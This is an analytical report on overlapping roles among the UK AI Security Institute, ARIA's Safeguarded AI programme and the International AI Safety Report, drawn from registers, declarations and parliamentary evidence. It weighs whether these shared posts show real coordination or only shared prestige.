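# Overlapping roles between UK AI safety bodies and the Safeguarded AI programme

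## The UK bodies involved and how to tell coordination from shared credibility

Since 2022 the UK government has supported work on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence through a few bodies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk research, including a programme called Safeguarded AI. In November 2023 the government also hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where it commissioned the International AI Safety Report.

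A few people have held posts in several of these bodies at once. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the report, was also scientific director of Safeguarded AI. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, chaired ARIA, represented the Prime Minister at Bletchley and was vice chair of AISI's advisory board. Overlapping roles like these could mean that the bodies worked together, or that they shared little beyond some well-known names. To tell which, one has to know who controls each body and what working together would look like from outside.

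### AISI and the changes of July 2026

AISI is part of central government. It grew out of a 2023 government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests the most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities and funds outside safety research. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement by the minister for AI, put its technical staff at more than 100. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), an earlier answer to Parliament, described its role as building up evidence on AI risks so that government can make better decisions. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs stressed that AISI is not a regulator, depends on the voluntary cooperation of AI companies, and has no statutory right of access to their models.

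AISI's money comes from government budgets, but the headline totals also include funding for other work. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions £500 million from the latest Budget, but that sum covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier model testing.

Until the summer of 2026, AISI was a directorate (an internal division) of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also sponsored ARIA. On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would divide DSIT's functions among other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gave AISI's destination as the Office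 for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two descriptions are compatible because this new office includes both No. 10 and the core functions of the Cabinet Office.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) now appears to sit at the centre of government, close to No. 10, although its website still describes it as a DSIT directorate. That description is almost certainly out of date. The Cabinet Office announced the institute's new vice-chair in September (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), and AISI's two directors wrote directly to the Prime Minister in November (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

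AISI's exact reporting line is less clear. According to the July announcements, a new AI Taskforce in the same office reports to the Cabinet Secretary and to Narayan, but they give no reporting line for AISI. The Cabinet Office also did not state who formally appointed the vice-chair. No Act of Parliament allocates the power to fill AISI's posts, so ministers and officials decide who holds it.

Parliament can question AISI through its select committees, though there has been some friction. In September 2026, the chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee complained to AISI's director that a request to meet, made almost two months earlier, had not been confirmed until that week (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI appeared on 13 October, on the last panel of a session the committee described in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into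 AI security risks* (2026).

### ARIA and Safeguarded AI

The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* created ARIA as a separate corporation that is not a servant or agent of the Crown. The Secretary of State still pays its grants and may attach conditions, appoints the chair and most of the other non-executive members, and can remove them on fairly open-ended grounds. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser has a seat by right. Ministers have much less say over the executives. The chair appoints them after consulting the other non-executives, and the Secretary of State can refuse consent only for reasons of national security. The first chief executive was an exception, appointed by the Secretary of State. Ministers can give ARIA directions under the Act only on national security grounds, and they cannot dissolve it in the first ten years after the Act passed.

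DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) contains the plainest promise of independence, which is that ARIA, "not ministers", decides on its programmes, and people with the relevant technical expertise decide which projects get money. The agreement itself creates no legal powers or responsibilities, and DSIT and ARIA were due to review it by January 2026. ARIA's independence therefore depends partly on a statute that gives ministers no general power to direct it, and partly on this agreement with DSIT, whose functions the government has since dispersed.

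ARIA's *become a programme director* confirms that the agency's sponsor is now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the renamed business department. A sponsor department passes on public money, monitors performance and takes ministers' concerns to the board. A minister's *Letter to Chair of BEIS Select Committee* gave ARIA's early budget as £800 million up to 2025/26. ARIA's chief executive answers to Parliament for its spending, and the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the public spending watchdog, examines its accounts.

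In November 2026, the Prime Minister asked AISI to publish, that same afternoon, a letter briefing him on AI risks, and he offered its expertise to other countries and to the AI companies. Outside national security, ministers have no comparable control over ARIA's research. They can tell AISI to take up a subject, but someone has to persuade ARIA, and a person with roles at both bodies would be well placed to do that.

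ARIA's chair, however, has limited formal power. The chair leads the board and picks the executives, while officials called Programme Directors design the programmes and choose what to fund. The Act also gives ARIA plenty of room to cooperate openly with other bodies. ARIA can take staff on secondment, put outsiders on its committees, and enter partnerships and joint ventures. Legal barriers would therefore not explain a finding that ARIA and AISI had shared very little.

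Safeguarded AI is an ARIA programme and has no separate legal existence. ARIA funds it, appoints its Programme Director and can redirect it. ARIA initially committed £59 million over four years, split across three technical areas (*Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024). The programme began changing direction in 2025 and now has two areas: software tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and applications in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million.

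The programme grew out of a family of approaches called Guaranteed Safe AI. Given a model of the world, their aim is to prove that an AI system will stay within a stated safety specification, or to put a numerical bound on the risk that it won't. For an AI that helps to balance a power grid, the specification might require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz and no cable to carry more than its rated load. The world model is a set of equations for how frequency and load respond when a power station or battery changes its output, with margins for whatever engineers cannot measure exactly. When the AI proposes an adjustment, a separate checker, which ARIA calls a "gatekeeper", works out whether the limits hold in every situation the model allows, or whether the chance of a breach stays below an agreed figure, such as one in a million. If so, the adjustment goes through.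 If the checker cannot establish this, it blocks the change and a conventional controller carries on. The attraction is that nobody has to trust the AI that made the proposal. The weak point is the world model, because the proof does not cover faults that the equations leave out.

### The summits and the International AI Safety Report

The AI summits are a series of meetings, with no permanent organisation that could employ or fund anyone. Each host government pays for its own event and decides who runs it. For the Bletchley summit, the Prime Minister chose his own representative. Representatives of 28 countries attended along with academics and companies, according to a Lords speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), and the summit produced the Bletchley declaration. South Korea, France and India later hosted summits.

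The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley meeting, reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage them. An international expert panel formed after the meeting, and the first full report came out in January 2025, according to the law firm Wiggin's *International AI Safety Report published*. The second followed on 3 February 2026, with more than 100 experts involved and the backing of over 30 countries, according to Hill Dickinson's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The UK government chose Bengio as chair, and the participating governments nominate members of the panel. AISI has provided the secretariat, the staff who organise the work. This working tie between AISI and the report is institutional and would exist under any chair.

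### Three explanations and a test

Coordination here means that one body had a traceable effect on another's decisions, money, staff time or technical work. It should leave evidence, such as a changed decision, a pooled fund, a loaned staff member or software that two teams built together. Shared credibility means that a body gains standing from a person's name or title without any such effect. For example, a funder that announces a Turing Award winner as its adviser may attract better applicants and kinder press coverage even if the adviser never changes a grant.

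The same names can also recur without coordination, because few people understand frontier AI, are known to ministers and will take a public post. If every body picks from this short list, their choices will look alike even if nobody has influenced anyone else. Influence is hardly needed to explain why Patrick Vallance and Demis Hassabis each appear more than once. Vallance joined ARIA's first board because he was Government Chief Scientific Adviser, later became a science minister in the department that sponsored ARIA, and since July 2026 has chaired the AI Taskforce, in the same office as AISI. Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, is listed among the advisers in ARIA's *Our team*, and was one of the people the Prime Minister rang in November 2026 to ask about AI risk.

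The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| Where to look | Coordination | Shared credibility | Same small pool of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, staff and products | Joint funds, secondments, shared tools | A name in announcements, nothing in the budget or the work | Separate projects that resemble each other |
| Timing | One body changes course after contact with the other | No change of course | The resemblance is older than the shared post |
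| When the person leaves | Joint work falters, or others have to take it over | Another famous name would do as well | The resemblance continues |
| Similar bodies with no shared people | They choose differently | No clear expectation | They make much the same choices |

Suppose AISI and Safeguarded AI both began funding research on mathematical proofs about software in the same year, while one scientist advised both. This alone would be consistent with every explanation. Minutes showing that ARIA rewrote a funding call after hearing AISI's plans would be evidence of coordination. If a foreign funder with no link to the scientist had made the same move that year, a small pool of experts or an event that everyone in the field noticed would be a more likely explanation.

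Holding posts at two bodies cannot itself count as "shared staff time", or every overlap would pass the test automatically. There has to be evidence that the person did work for one body on behalf of the other, or that staff of the two bodies worked together. Even then, coordination between two bodies does not show that the person they shared brought it about. Until July 2026, DSIT contained AISI and sponsored ARIA, and the framework agreement made DSIT officials responsible for keeping ARIA informed of government policy. Those officials could have arranged a joint project without Clifford or Bengio. The break-up of DSIT has weakened that channel but not closed it, since Narayan's post spans the Cabinet Office and ARIA's new sponsor department.

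The explanations can all be true of one person. A body may choose someone from the short list, gain prestige from the appointment, and later change a decision on that person's advice. So the test works better on individual decisions than on a whole career.

### How much silence in the records is worth

No public record of contact exists for many of these decisions. The lack of a record is stronger evidence against contact if any contact would likely have been recorded.

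Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there is a 50% chance two officials discussed a programme, and that such a talk has a 10% chance of leaving a public trace. Finding no trace then lowers the probability that they talked only from 50% to about 47%. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that a joint grant exists, and that such a grant has a 95% chance of appearing in a published list. Finding no grant listed then lowers the probability that it exists from 50% to about 5%.

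ARIA's rules should make pooled money fairly easy to find, but not conversations. Its framework agreement commits it to publish the recipients of its programme funding, except where national security is at stake. However, ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can ask a public body for its documents. People can send requests about ARIA to its sponsor department instead, but under the agreement ARIA is not expected to provide information to help answer them. AISI is part of a government department, so the Act does cover it, though officials can withhold policy advice and security material. ARIA's files count as public records, so some may reach the archives eventually. For now, a lack of joint grants is decent evidence that ARIA and AISI did not pool money, while a lack of minutes or emails is very weak evidence that their people did not talk.

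## What registers and appointment notices show about who held which posts

Formal posts are better documented than conversations. ARIA publishes a register of interests for its board members, committee members and Programme Directors. DSIT published similar declarations for AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, and for Clifford. These records and a few appointment notices give dates for most of the posts that seven people held.

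Besides Clifford and Bengio, the seven include David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad, who designed Safeguarded AI as its Programme Director, and Nora Ammann, who worked on the programme with him. Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired AISI and the Taskforce before it. Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist. Dame Angela McLean has an automatic seat on ARIA's board as Government Chief Scientific Adviser. In the table, "by" marks the earliest dated record of a post, so the person may have started earlier.

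| Person | AISI, or the Taskforce before it | ARIA and Safeguarded AI | Summits and the International AI Safety Report | Overlap on record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Vice chair of the Taskforce's advisory board by 7 September 2023; on AISI's board from 3 November 2023, end date unknown | Chair by September 2023, due to leave on 6 November 2026 | Prime Minister's summit representative, 1 August to 2 November 2023 | Yes |
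| Yoshua Bengio | On the Taskforce's advisory board by 7 September 2023; later an adviser to the Alignment Project | Scientific Director from August 2024, end date unknown | Chair of the report from November 2023 | Yes |
| David Dalrymple | Unpaid adviser by 8 September 2023, still on the register in January 2026 | Programme Director, on the register from September 2023 to January 2026 | Senior adviser to the first full report | Yes |
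| Angela McLean | None found | Board member by September 2023 | UK member of the report's original panel, replaced by July 2025 | Yes, through her government job |
| Nora Ammann | None found | Safeguarded AI staff, on no edition of the register | None found | No |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair from June 2023, with a term due to end on 9 December 2025 | None found | None found | No |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist, from April 2024 to 2026 | None found | None found | No |

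Only Clifford and Dalrymple held roles with both ARIA and AISI itself for a long period, more than two years each if the register is right. Bengio's main overlap was between ARIA and the report.

### Clifford's three posts

DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) dates his work as the Prime Minister's summit representative from 1 August to 2 November 2023, when the Bletchley meeting ended. He chaired ARIA throughout. It is less clear when he joined the Taskforce's advisory board. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced the board, with Clifford as vice chair, in its first progress report on 7 September, and ARIA's register listed all three posts a day later. The three posts therefore overlapped for at least 57 days. If Clifford had joined the board by the start of August, the overlap was 94 days, the most the summit dates allow.

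DSIT's declaration alone would suggest that he never held three of these posts at once, because it leaves out the Taskforce's board and starts his AISI post on 3 November 2023, the day after the summit post ended. The government had just turned the Taskforce into AISI, which probably explains the date. The declaration also lists him as a member of AISI's advisory board in one place and as AISI's vice-chair in another.

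Clifford's appointment may well have made coordination easier, but it does not by itself show that coordination took place. The Taskforce's progress report stated that the appointment "demonstrates the level of coordination across UK initiatives around frontier AI". However, the report mentions ARIA only in Clifford's biography, and the partnerships it describes are with outside groups such as RAND and the security firm Trail of Bits, and with the data science team at No. 10.

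The Taskforce and the summit shared some work, as several of those outside groups were helping the Taskforce to assess AI risks in time for the Bletchley meeting. But the two teams would probably have worked together whoever sat on the advisory board, because Hogarth already reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the DSIT Secretary of State, and the summit was the Prime Minister's project.

DSIT gave Clifford a one-year term as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities from 13 January 2025, and did not expect the job to conflict with his existing roles at ARIA and AISI. It is unclear how much of the year he served. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025, but ARIA's register still listed Clifford as the Prime Minister's adviser on 9 January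 2026. That entry could have been formally correct, because his scheduled term had three days left, or it could have been months out of date.

### Bengio, the advisory board and the report's panel

Bengio was on the same Taskforce board as Clifford. A government notice headed *International AI Safety Report* dates the announcement of Bengio's chairmanship to the Bletchley summit. By then he had been advising the UK government for at least eight weeks. He took the ARIA post after becoming chair.

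He became Scientific Director of Safeguarded AI in August 2024, three months after the interim version of the report and about five months before the first full one. No end date for the ARIA post has turned up. If he still held it when the second report came out in February 2026, he had combined it with the chairmanship for about 18 months. It is unclear whether he kept his seat when the Taskforce's board became AISI's. If he did, he held three posts at once for much longer than Clifford, who did so for eight to thirteen weeks in 2023.

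None of the other five founding members of the Taskforce's board appears in ARIA's registers or on the list of the report's panel from July 2025. The five were Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; two national security officials, Matt Collins and Alex van Someren; and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

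That list, in the government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), covers nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The UK's nominee was Chris Johnson, the chief scientific adviser at DSIT. None of the seven people in the table was on the list by then, although McLean had been the UK's nominee to the original panel. Little can be read into her overlap. Canada nominated its chief science adviser and New Zealand chose one from a ministry, so a science adviser like McLean would have been an obvious choice even without her seat at ARIA.

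The first full report's list of contributors includes two people with links to ARIA. Dalrymple was one of the senior advisers, on a report whose chair was also the Scientific Director of his own programme. Nicole Wheeler, one of the writers, became an ARIA Programme Director a few months after publication, though in a different field from Safeguarded AI.

### Dalrymple's advisory role at AISI

Dalrymple's unpaid role at AISI is the most direct personal link between the institute and Safeguarded AI, since he chose what the programme funded. The link goes back further than his entry in the latest register suggests. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests*, dated 8 September 2023, already lists him as an unpaid adviser to the Frontier AI Taskforce.

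The entry carries an asterisk, which ARIA used for interests that might change once a Programme Director's contract began. Dalrymple was apparently advising the Taskforce before he formally started at ARIA. His consultancy for Protocol Labs, a technology company, also had an asterisk. By October 2024 the register no longer listed the consultancy but still listed the advisory role.

ARIA seems to have recruited someone who already knew the government's new AI safety team. Any similarity between that team's ideas and the early plans for Safeguarded AI may therefore predate the overlap in roles, which matters for the timing test.

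The five editions give the two men's government AI roles as follows:

| Date of register | Clifford | Dalrymple |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2023 | Summit representative; vice chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board | Unpaid adviser, Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 10 October 2024 | Vice chair of the AI Safety Institute's advisory board | Unpaid adviser, AI Safety Institute |
| 11 April 2025 | The same, plus Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities | Unpaid adviser, AI Security Institute |
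| 21 July 2025 | No change | No change |
| 9 January 2026 | No change | No change |

Dalrymple's entry has been kept up to date. It reflects both of AISI's name changes, and ARIA reworded another of his interests between July 2025 and January 2026. It is therefore fairly likely that he was still an AISI adviser at the start of 2026, some 28 months after the first record.

Clifford's entry deserves less trust. The April 2025 edition used the institute's new name in Dalrymple's entry but the old one in Clifford's, and ARIA had still not corrected Clifford's in January 2026, 11 months after the name changed. DSIT's declaration independently confirms that Clifford was on AISI's board in February 2025, 15 months after he joined it. For the following 11 months, there is little evidence other than the register. London Tech Week's *Matt Clifford CBE*, a speaker biography, also calls him vice chair,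 but it is undated and uses the old name.

However, the use of an old name is weak evidence on its own. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), published in July 2026, still refers to a collaboration agreement with the "UK AI Safety Institute", although ARIA signed that agreement in July 2025, five months after the institute was renamed.

### What the registers leave out

In the January 2026 edition, only two of 27 people, Clifford and Dalrymple, list a role at AISI. They are also the only two who do in each earlier edition. This is decent evidence that few people on ARIA's board or among its Programme Directors had a formal post at the institute, but much weaker evidence about everyone else at ARIA.

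The register does not cover Bengio, because Scientific Director was an advisory post in one programme. He is also not among the eight external advisers listed in ARIA's annual report, who advise the agency as a whole. Neither document shows that Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has worked with ARIA. Ammann is missing from all five editions of the register, so it cannot show whether she had outside roles. It would also omit an AISI employee who informally advised one of ARIA's programmes.

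The register has gaps even for the people it should cover. According to the annual report, three new board members served for the whole financial year from 1 April 2025, but the register's 11 April edition includes none of them. One of the three, Max Jaderberg, had nothing to declare in the July 2025 edition but was listed as president of Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug discovery company, in January 2026. He may have taken a new job in between, or the first entry may have been incomplete. Jacques Carolan is missing from the January 2026 edition, although the annual report lists him as a Programme Director leading a second neurotechnology programme. ARIA promises quarterly updates, but the latest edition found is from January 2026.

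ARIA also removes interests from its register once they expire. Readers can find a past role only by comparing old editions, which gives only a range of dates for when it ended. Clifford's summit post, for example, disappears between September 2023 and October 2024. DSIT's declaration gives the exact end date, 2 November 2023.

ARIA collects but does not publish details of personal shareholdings and the interests of relatives and other connected people. DSIT publishes some of this information, and its declaration for Clifford shows how much ARIA can leave unpublished. The declaration lists about 40 direct investments and mentions a family member who was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit, and had been on secondment to DSIT.

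The declarations also show business ties between Hogarth, AISI's chair, and Clifford, the vice chair of its advisory board. Clifford had invested in Phasecraft, a quantum software company that Hogarth chaired. He had also invested in a fund called Plural Platform, which appears to belong to Plural, the venture capital firm where Hogarth was a partner. There is no sign that these ties affected any decision about ARIA or AISI. They fit the "small pool" explanation rather well, since two investors who moved in the same circles both helped to lead the same institute.

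The largest gap in these records is what people did in their posts. No entry gives the hours Dalrymple spent advising AISI, the subjects he covered or the staff he spoke to. The role was unpaid, so the accounts will not show a salary or fee either. ARIA's annual report records four regular meetings of its own board in the year to March 2026, but none of the registers, declarations or appointment notices gives even the date of a meeting of AISI's advisory board. They also don't show how often that board's vice chair spoke to AISI's leaders.

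Joint work can also happen without overlapping roles. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that in his first few days at the institute he had to help word the Seoul commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at the 2024 summit, to get the technical details right. This counts as coordination because AISI staff time went into a summit text, but Irving did it as an ordinary part of his job.

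### Who has left and who followed

Hogarth's final term as chair was due to end on 9 December 2025, according to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025). The document shows one renewal, in December 2024, and gives two start dates, 12 June and 14 June 2023. DSIT last updated it in February 2025, before the term ended, and no known announcement confirms that he left in December or that anyone replaced him.

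Ollie Ilott came from No. 10 to run the Taskforce in 2023 and became AISI's founding director. He was then promoted to interim director general for AI at DSIT, and AISI hired Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's AI chief, as interim director. Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

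Ilott now leads the government's new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). This is a different body from the 2023 Taskforce. There is no record of Ilott holding a post at ARIA, but he was the senior AI official at DSIT for part of 2025 and 2026. That makes him at least as plausible as Clifford as a go-between for AISI and ARIA in that period.

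Irving started at AISI in April 2024. About two years later, he announced in an undated post that he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. The post mentions AISI's results on Mythos, an Anthropic model that first became available to selected organisations in April 2026, so he must have written it after that. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, has since introduced him on its podcast as the cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new group working on how to align superintelligent AI.

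Geoffrey Irving planned to stay on as an adviser to AISI. He is also connected to Bengio outside the UK bodies, through LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded. LawZero's website has a profile of Irving, but it does not explain what he does there and still gives his old AISI title. Any joint work between AISI and Bengio could have come about through a link like this, which neither ARIA's register nor DSIT's declarations would record.

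ARIA reappointed Clifford in September 2025 for a term running to 14 August 2030, but on 6 September 2026 he decided to step down, after news of his job at the AI company Anthropic. In a letter, the science minister kept him on until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor (McDonald, 2026). Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist from the US defence research agency DARPA, had already replaced Ilan Gur as ARIA's chief executive in February 2026.

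It is less clear whether, or when, Clifford left AISI's advisory board. The Cabinet Office did not mention him when it announced Leung as AISI's vice-chair in September 2026. She was to give up her full-time jobs as chief technology officer and Prime Minister's adviser at the end of that month. Vice-chair of the institute and vice-chair of its advisory board may be different posts, although DSIT had used both descriptions for Clifford. If Leung did replace him, AISI's vice-chair now comes from its own staff and has no known post at ARIA.

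## What the people involved have said about their several roles

Registers list people's posts but not the work they did in them. The best source for that work is what Clifford, Hogarth and their colleagues told parliamentary committees between 2023 and 2025. They described the Taskforce working closely with the Bletchley summit team, and an introduction that probably helped Bengio become chair of the International AI Safety Report. Clifford also said that his government work had earned ARIA goodwill in its sponsor department. Nobody described ARIA and AISI changing each other's work, but nobody asked about it in the hearings on ARIA.

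### How the 2023 appointments came about

Clifford seems to have been involved before he had any formal post. According to TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024), he helped design the Frontier AI Taskforce in the spring of 2023. The Kennedy Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI* credits him with helping to create AISI.

He was already chairing ARIA by then, so if this is right, ARIA's chair helped shape the team that became AISI. That would count as ARIA's influence only if he brought something from ARIA with him, and TIME names the UK's Vaccine Taskforce as the model. Neither account explains which features of the new team were his idea, and both are short profiles, which tend to present their subjects favourably. TIME describes Clifford as hoping to bridge the gap between governments and AI companies.

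Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023) that he was 11 weeks into an unpaid job, which he did alongside his usual one. He had been told to build a research team quickly. When he arrived, the only person he found in DSIT with a background in machine learning was the Secretary of State's special adviser. By September he had ten people with expertise in frontier AI. When peers pressed him about his advisory board, he named five of its members but not Clifford, its vice chair. The omission may mean little, since he was mostly explaining how the board brought AI researchers together with the security services.

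Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford, as his two representatives for the summit. Clifford gave his account six days after the summit ended, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Emran Mian, the DSIT director general for digital technologies, sat beside him.

Mian credited Hogarth with building the Taskforce's advisory board, and said that this "was how we got to know Yoshua Bengio". Clifford called it an achievement for the UK to have persuaded Bengio to chair the report. He said one reason for wanting Bengio was that Bengio saw the urgency and felt able to commit to having something ready for the next summit, six months later.

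Mian's remark carries some weight because he made it in passing, while answering a question about where AISI would find its experts. It suggests that Bengio's seat on the Taskforce's board helped him become chair of the report. That would be a modest case of coordination, in which one body's recruitment affected a decision about another.

Bengio was also a Turing Award winner, so officials hardly needed an advisory board to know of him and might well have called him anyway. The board added personal acquaintance, which matters more when there are only a few weeks to organise a summit. Neither witness said who approached him. Bengio's own post at ARIA played no part, because he took it nine months later.

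### What the Taskforce and the summit did for each other

Clifford told the Commons committee that the summit mattered most for putting AI safety on the international agenda, and that in the summer his team would probably have settled for that alone. On the first day, all 28 countries, including China, discussed the risks. On the second day, ministers from those countries agreed to produce the report that Bengio would chair, while Sunak met a smaller group of like-minded countries and nine AI companies to agree on testing new models before their release.

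Taskforce researchers opened each of the summit's roundtables by presenting early findings, some of which had not yet been peer-reviewed. Clifford described one demonstration in which a language model gave less ambitious advice when a question's wording suggested that the user was working class. An MP asked whether the committee could see the presentations, and Mian promised a response.

The summit helped the Taskforce in return. Three leading AI companies had already promised it access to their models, and at Bletchley nine companies agreed to testing by governments. In principle, that tripled the number of companies whose unreleased models AISI could examine. Clifford said the agreement was not a law and the companies could in theory withdraw from it the next day. Officials were also still negotiating the detailed terms with the first three companies.

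These claims that one body changed another's work are fairly credible, because they concern specific events that a roomful of people witnessed. Hogarth had also told the Lords committee seven weeks before the summit that his team was working towards it, so Clifford and Mian did not think up the link afterwards.

It is much less clear that the link depended on Clifford. He was vice chair of the advisory board while negotiating promises that would benefit AISI, and this may have given him a better idea of what its researchers needed, but he never said so. When an MP asked how DSIT would avoid duplicating the AI work of the G7 and the planned US safety institute, Mian answered that the same civil servants and ministers had worked on both the G7 process and the summit. Shared staff could also explain the link between the Taskforce and the summit, since DSIT staff ran both.

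Neil Lawrence, a witness from outside the Taskforce who appeared alongside Hogarth, was less impressed with the government's coordination. Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had sat on the government's AI Council, complained that existing research programmes had received little attention amid the excitement. He had been confused to see the government announcing a safety summit and a £30 million hub for responsible AI at the same time, apparently without connecting them. He attributed this to a new department still getting organised. Lawrence also had a stake in the matter, because he had helped prepare for the hub.

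### What Clifford said his government work did for ARIA

Lord Borwick came closest to raising Clifford's overlapping roles when he asked whether acting as a consultant to the Secretary of State confused Clifford's independence as ARIA's chair (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2024).

Clifford replied that DSIT had respected ARIA's independence in spirit as well as in law. He hoped his unpaid, part-time work for the department had been "an asset for ARIA". He said it had deepened his relationships with officials and politicians, which would help him argue for ARIA's budget at the next spending review.

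This claim about access is believable, because a chair who already knows the ministers will find it easier to get a hearing. However, it concerns ARIA's standing with the people who fund it, not any work with AISI. The benefit of Clifford's second job is also hard to separate from advantages ARIA would have had without it. In the same session, Clifford said it probably helped that the new science minister, Patrick Vallance, had been on ARIA's founding board. He also praised the Government Chief Scientific Adviser's seat on the board for connecting ARIA with the rest of the public sector.

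Five days after Clifford joined AISI's advisory board, by DSIT's dates, an MP asked him why he was not going to work for the institute. He joked that his shareholders were patient, but not infinitely so, and said he would support the institute in whatever way it asked. A year later, he gave the Lords committee two examples of his work for DSIT: the summit and the AI opportunities plan, which he was then leading. He did not mention the advisory board, although TIME had described him as its vice chair two months earlier.

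This need not have been concealment, since the post was public and the MP in 2023 was presumably asking about a full-time job. But an adviser who considered the board an important channel between AISI and ARIA would probably have mentioned it, especially to peers who had asked about his other roles. He gave no example in any of this evidence of anything he did as vice chair.

Clifford also told peers in 2024 and MPs in 2025 that ARIA's board does not intervene in individual programmes. Major funding decisions went to Ilan Gur, the chief executive, for approval. If the board kept to this rule, Clifford had no formal way of passing AISI's views on to Safeguarded AI. He could still have influenced the programme by speaking privately to Gur or Dalrymple, but no witness described such a conversation.

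ARIA's more usual route to government was through DSIT, which then also contained AISI. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Clifford said that ARIA dealt with government through DSIT's sponsorship team and tended to use DSIT as its channel to other departments. Gur and his finance chief met Alex Jones, a senior DSIT official, every month or two. ARIA's chief of staff was in regular touch with the sponsorship team, partly to discuss how to share ARIA's lessons with other parts of government.

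Clifford's testimony also helps with two dates the registers leave uncertain. In 2023 he told MPs that his last day on the summit job would be 10 November, eight days after the end date DSIT later published. In September 2025 he spoke of having left No. 10, so his entry in ARIA's January 2026 register was at least four months out of date.

### What the committees did not ask about ARIA and AISI

At the September 2025 hearing, MPs asked 73 questions on subjects including failed projects, regional funding and copyright. None asked how ARIA and AISI divided their work, or how Clifford had combined his role as chair with advising the Prime Minister. A year later, after Clifford had moved to Anthropic, Onwurah, who had chaired the session, pressed ministers about his conflicts of interest.

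Gur told the Lords committee in 2024 that, before approving a programme, ARIA checked that it differed enough from what others were already funding. He gave the example of a programme on forecasting climate tipping points. Its directors consulted the research councils and realised that part of what they needed already existed. The Met Office and the National Physical Laboratory became formal partners, and ARIA avoided paying to build the same thing again. A similar account of a conversation, a changed plan and a named partner would show that Safeguarded AI had coordinated with AISI, but Gur did not offer one.

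In 2025, an MP asked whether the UK could lead the world in AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are safe and reliable. Clifford mentioned AISI in his answer and said he hoped it would attract "complementary talent" to the UK. Gur then discussed Safeguarded AI. He said Dalrymple had noticed how little contact there was between AI researchers and mathematicians who work on formal proof, and had looked for industries where mathematical guarantees would make AI easier to adopt. One result was a project by the University of Birmingham and the drug company AstraZeneca on letting AI control the manufacture of medicines. Although the two men gave their answers consecutively, neither connected AISI with Safeguarded AI.

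ARIA had signed its collaboration agreement with AISI that July, only weeks before, yet its leaders did not mention it. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that less formal contact never happened.

Their incentives are also mixed. People usually like to describe their jobs as useful, and Clifford had good reason to tell peers that his contacts were good for ARIA. But the committee he was speaking to cared about ARIA's independence, and it might have reacted badly to hearing that a government institute had influenced ARIA's research, even if the influence was sensible.

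Gur, who was about to leave ARIA, gave the most candid account. Onwurah asked him what ARIA's outside advisers, including the chief executive of Google DeepMind, did. Gur told the Commons committee that ARIA had recruited them to signal its ambition to talented researchers in different fields. He said they were a helpful sounding board but had no role in governance and did not see confidential information. He was more or less saying that they lent ARIA credibility, and he had little to gain from playing down the role of such distinguished advisers. Bengio was not one of them, and his post in Safeguarded AI may have involved a good deal more. Still, ARIA was clearly willing to appoint eminent people largely for the effect of their names.

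Clifford also appeared as ARIA's chair in the Business and Trade Committee's *Committee oral evidence* (2025), for an inquiry into industrial strategy. The Lords science committee followed up its own session in January with Brown's *Letter from Baroness Brown of Cambridge to Ilan Gur and Matt Clifford* (2025). Clifford and Gur replied the next month in *Letter from Matt Clifford and Ilan Gur, Chair and CEO of ARIA* (2025).

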